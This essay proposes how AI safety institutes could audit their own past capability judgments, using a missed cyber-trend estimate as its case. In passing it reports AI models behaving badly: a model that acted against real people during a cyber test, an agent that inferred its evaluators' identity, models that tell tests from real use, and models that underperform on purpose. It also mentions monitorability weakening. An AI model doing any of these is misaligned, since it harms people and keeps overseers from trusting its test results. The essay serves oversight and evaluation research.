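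Someone outside the testing teams should draw the sample. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office chooses topics based partly on their strategic importance and on concerns people have raised. That is sensible for two evaluations a year, but a judgment that worries nobody is unlikely to be chosen this way.

The cyber estimate would probably qualify as an important judgment. It attracts attention because events overtook it, so reviewing it alone would be unfair. In the same report, AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed" at copying themselves across the internet in real-world conditions. Even if that judgment has held up, reviewers should examine whether the tests behind it were any better.

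### Re-rating it on the old evidence

The raters need a file containing only what the institute knew, or could easily have found out, by a cut-off date. Each rater should write down an estimate before discussing the case. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly read the argument separately and noted their concerns before analysing it together.

For the cyber estimate, the cut-off would be November 2025. The file would include AISI's test results, METR's published results on software tasks, and the limitations AISI acknowledged in its report. For some models released before 2025, AISI had tested later versions instead of the original ones, and it warned that this could make progress look slower than it was. AISI also had not always built the best supporting software for each model. Two weeks of work on that software raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points.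 Weak software makes models look less capable, but it distorts the trend only if it affects newer models more than older ones.

The file would leave out the two models that later beat the trend. It would also leave out AISI's finding, published in March 2026, that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI explained that extra budget had rarely changed results before, but that this seemed to have changed since November 2025. Staff made the estimate that same month, so raters should not blame them for relying on a token limit that autumn.

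The most useful test would be to refit the trend using only the November data but starting in late 2024, as AISI did in February. If the result were about five months, staff could already have seen the faster pace. If it were about eight months, the acceleration probably came later. The answer might be unclear, because a year of results covers only a handful of leading models.

Hiding the outcome is hard when everyone in the field has heard of Claude Mythos Preview. Organisers could remove names and dates from the data, mix the case with less famous ones, and recruit statisticians who don't follow AI. To reduce hindsight bias, they should also ask each rater to describe two or three other ways the next six months could have gone.

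### Classifying the error

The reviewers would next list the possible causes and ask which ones staff could have recognised at the time.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Could staff have known in November 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress sped up afterwards | Two models tested in 2026 beat both trends | No |
| The trend line started too early | The February fit began in late 2024 and gave 4.7 months | Perhaps; the refit would help to show this |
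| The token limit hid progress | For recent models, the trend is about 60% steeper with a much larger budget | Probably not |
| The summary was firmer than the analysis | It left out "upper bound" | Yes |

The December report used the task length at which models succeed half the time, and the February estimate used an 80% success rate. That change doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates, because according to AISI, the earlier data gave eight months at both rates.

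AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of the token limit by comparing budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the 60% applied to the February estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9, although AISI calculated the two figures from different sets of models. If AISI used the same limit in November and February, the limit can't explain why those estimates differ, but it could have made both doubling times too long.

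The outcome is also uncertain. AISI had no cyber task in this set longer than 12 hours, and the newest models succeeded at nearly all the longest ones, so it could not tell how much longer a task they could complete. On the public evidence, AISI's one clearly avoidable fault was the firm wording of its summary, though the refit could reveal a second.

### Publishing, replying and checking

A finding of this kind could fit on two pages. The staff who made the estimate should be able to correct factual errors but not rewrite the conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits of companies. The institute's head would then publicly accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. The IMF gives management six months to plan its response, but an AI safety institute might have replaced the tests by then, so 30 days would be better.

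In this case the reviewers might recommend repeating any upper bound in summaries and press releases, giving a range, and reporting the trend at several token budgets. AISI has already made some of the necessary disclosures. It published its internal February estimate in May, and that summer it explained how much the token limit had hidden. It could add one document that brings together the original claim, the causes of the error, and its reply.

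The last step is to find out whether anything changed. AISI reports that it now tests leading models at several budgets and is working out the smallest budget that gives an informative result. A year later, a checker could see whether AISI's reports include these results, and whether its next estimate has held up better than the last.

AISI has already followed up on its own promises once, after the July accident in which a model acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The follow-up was quick and specific, but AISI checked its own work. An outsider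 could test the new controls by trying to get a model past them.

### What does not carry over from economics

The IMF's evaluations would be too slow for AI, but evaluators spend much of their time finding evidence. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office says an evaluation goes faster if it has a narrow scope, readily available information and little need for outside consultants. An audit of one registered judgment could meet all three conditions and take only weeks.

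AISI has already revisited one of its own warnings. In May 2026 it warned that the means of overseeing AI systems were likely to weaken unless someone intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the relevant properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". An auditor can score the predicted direction because AISI published it in advance, but to score the speed, the auditor would need to know how fast AISI had expected the change to be.

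Even a quick audit will often concern a model that few people still use. The audit is still worth doing if the method behind the judgment is in use, as AISI's token limit was when newer models arrived. People can also keep relying on a judgment after its evidence is out of date. DeepMind assumes, according to the reviewers of its safety case, that if one model stays below an alert threshold, models the company develops before the next round of tests also lack the dangerous ability. The register should give such an assumption an expiry date, because developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last.

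Successful warnings are also hard to score. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported. If they do and attacks then fail, the warning will look exaggerated. Institutes can partly avoid this by registering conditional claims, such as what would happen to a network whose owner had not followed the advice. AISI's Zero Energy findings are already conditional because they describe models with their cyber safeguards off, so a year without attacks by public users would not contradict them.

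Unlike inflation, AI models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, and may behave better during the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent confined to its research platform had worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. AISI has also found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, though by December 2025 it had not detected one doing so unprompted.

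If a model did hold back, raters who received the old file would repeat the original mistake. The institute would need to run new tests on the old model, which is possible only if the company still provides it. Institutes could ask companies to keep a few old versions available. Institutes should also keep full transcripts and record any sign that a model suspected it was being tested. Auditors should be most doubtful of reassuring results, because a model that hid its abilities or behaved unusually well would produce them. The problem may be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening.

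Secrecy limits who can read the file, but an institute could still publish how many secret judgments it reviewed and how many were sound. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each secret entry on the day staff wrote it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. When the institute later released the entry, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it. Staff would need to add random characters to each entry before computing the hash, or outsiders could guess short entries and test their guesses against the code.

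### Who should do it?

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit reporting to a board | Builds up knowledge and can follow findings for years | Expensive, and the board may not want bad news | A large company |
| Annual report by staff | Cheap, and its authors understand the tests | They may excuse colleagues or themselves | A small institute |
| Invited outsider | Has less reason to protect the institution | Must learn the work quickly, and comes only when asked | Either, after a serious error |
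| Peer review by another national institute | Understands the tests and may be able to read secret material | May share the same errors and want to stay friendly | A small institute, as a check on its staff report |

A small institute has too few staff who weren't involved in the original judgments to run a permanent audit unit. An annual staff report is more realistic, provided the institute publishes as much of the data and code as it safely can, as the Bank of England did for its forecasts. A visitor from another institute could draw the random sample of judgments and re-rate some of them.

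The institutes could use their existing relationships to review each other's past judgments. AISI and its American counterpart have tested models together, and AISI says it agreed in 2026 to collaborate with the Australian AI Safety Institute on best practice in AI evaluation and share research findings. But partners who publish joint assessments can't independently review them, and two institutes that take turns reviewing each other have a reason to be lenient. A rota would help, with Britain reviewing Australia, Australia reviewing Germany and Germany reviewing Britain, for example. Even so, institutes that use the same tests and token limits could all miss the same flaw, so the review team should include someone from outside AI testing. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office warns that joint evaluations are difficult when institutions have different mandates, procedures and timetables.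 Reviewers who follow the host institute's timetable would avoid some of this difficulty.

A large AI company can afford a permanent audit unit and makes enough judgments to keep it busy. The unit should report to the board, because the managers who decide on releases rely on the judgments under review. Directors also have a financial interest in the company, so an embedded evaluator such as METR should draw the sample and have the right to publish the overall results. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

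AISI could propose a common format for registers, which would make companies' judgments easier to compare. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and describes plans to develop better ones with companies. AISI does not want to impose requirements on them, so a company that disliked its own record could decline to use the format.

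### Vague writing, critics and staff time

People who expect to be scored may write judgments that are too vague to score. An institute can weaken this incentive by publishing scores for teams and methods rather than named individuals, and by counting such vagueness as a fault. The check at registration also helps, because a colleague has to approve the judgment before anyone knows the outcome.

Staff could still protect themselves by registering only easy questions, or by adding "this is not a forecast" to everything. Reviewers should therefore compare the register with the advice the institute gave, and report as a finding any conclusion that ministers relied on but staff never registered.

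Critics will also use admitted errors against the institution. A newspaper could report that AISI had "got AI hacking wrong" and ignore the reasons. Publishing the whole sample helps, because "three of 20 judgments were unsound" is harder to distort than a report of one error. A fixed annual date also helps, because it stops the institute from delaying publication until it would attract less attention. Some errors will become public anyway, as the one in the cyber estimate did when new models arrived.

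These are fairly good answers for a public institute. AISI published an account of its July accident in August and was still testing OpenAI's newest models that autumn, so it kept at least some of its access after the admission. That is only one case, though, and admitting to an accident is different from admitting to years of poor judgment. Companies face a greater danger because lawyers can use a self-audit as evidence against them. A company might reasonably give the full report only to its board and embedded evaluators, and publish the totals and the changes it has made. Outsiders would learn less, but the company could still correct its methods.

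The remaining objection is that staff should spend their time testing new models. If three raters each spend a day on every judgment, and organising and writing up the audit takes as long again, an audit of 20 judgments takes 120 working days, or a little over half of one person's year. For an institute with 100 technical staff, that is about 0.5% of their time, close to the share of the IMF's budget that goes to its evaluation office. For a team of ten it would be about 5%, so they should probably review five judgments instead. A day per rater is enough only for narrow claims. Broader ones take longer, and the review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months.

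Reviewing past judgments can improve later tests. When AISI studied its token limit, it found that the limit could cut the measured task length for the best models to about a seventh. A new set of tests with the same limit would probably have repeated the error. But AISI found this through ordinary research on its methods, without a self-audit, so the example supports questioning old assumptions more than it supports a formal procedure. An institute could try a formal self-audit for three years and record each test, rating or piece of advice that changed as a result. If nothing had changed by then, the staff would be better employed on new models.
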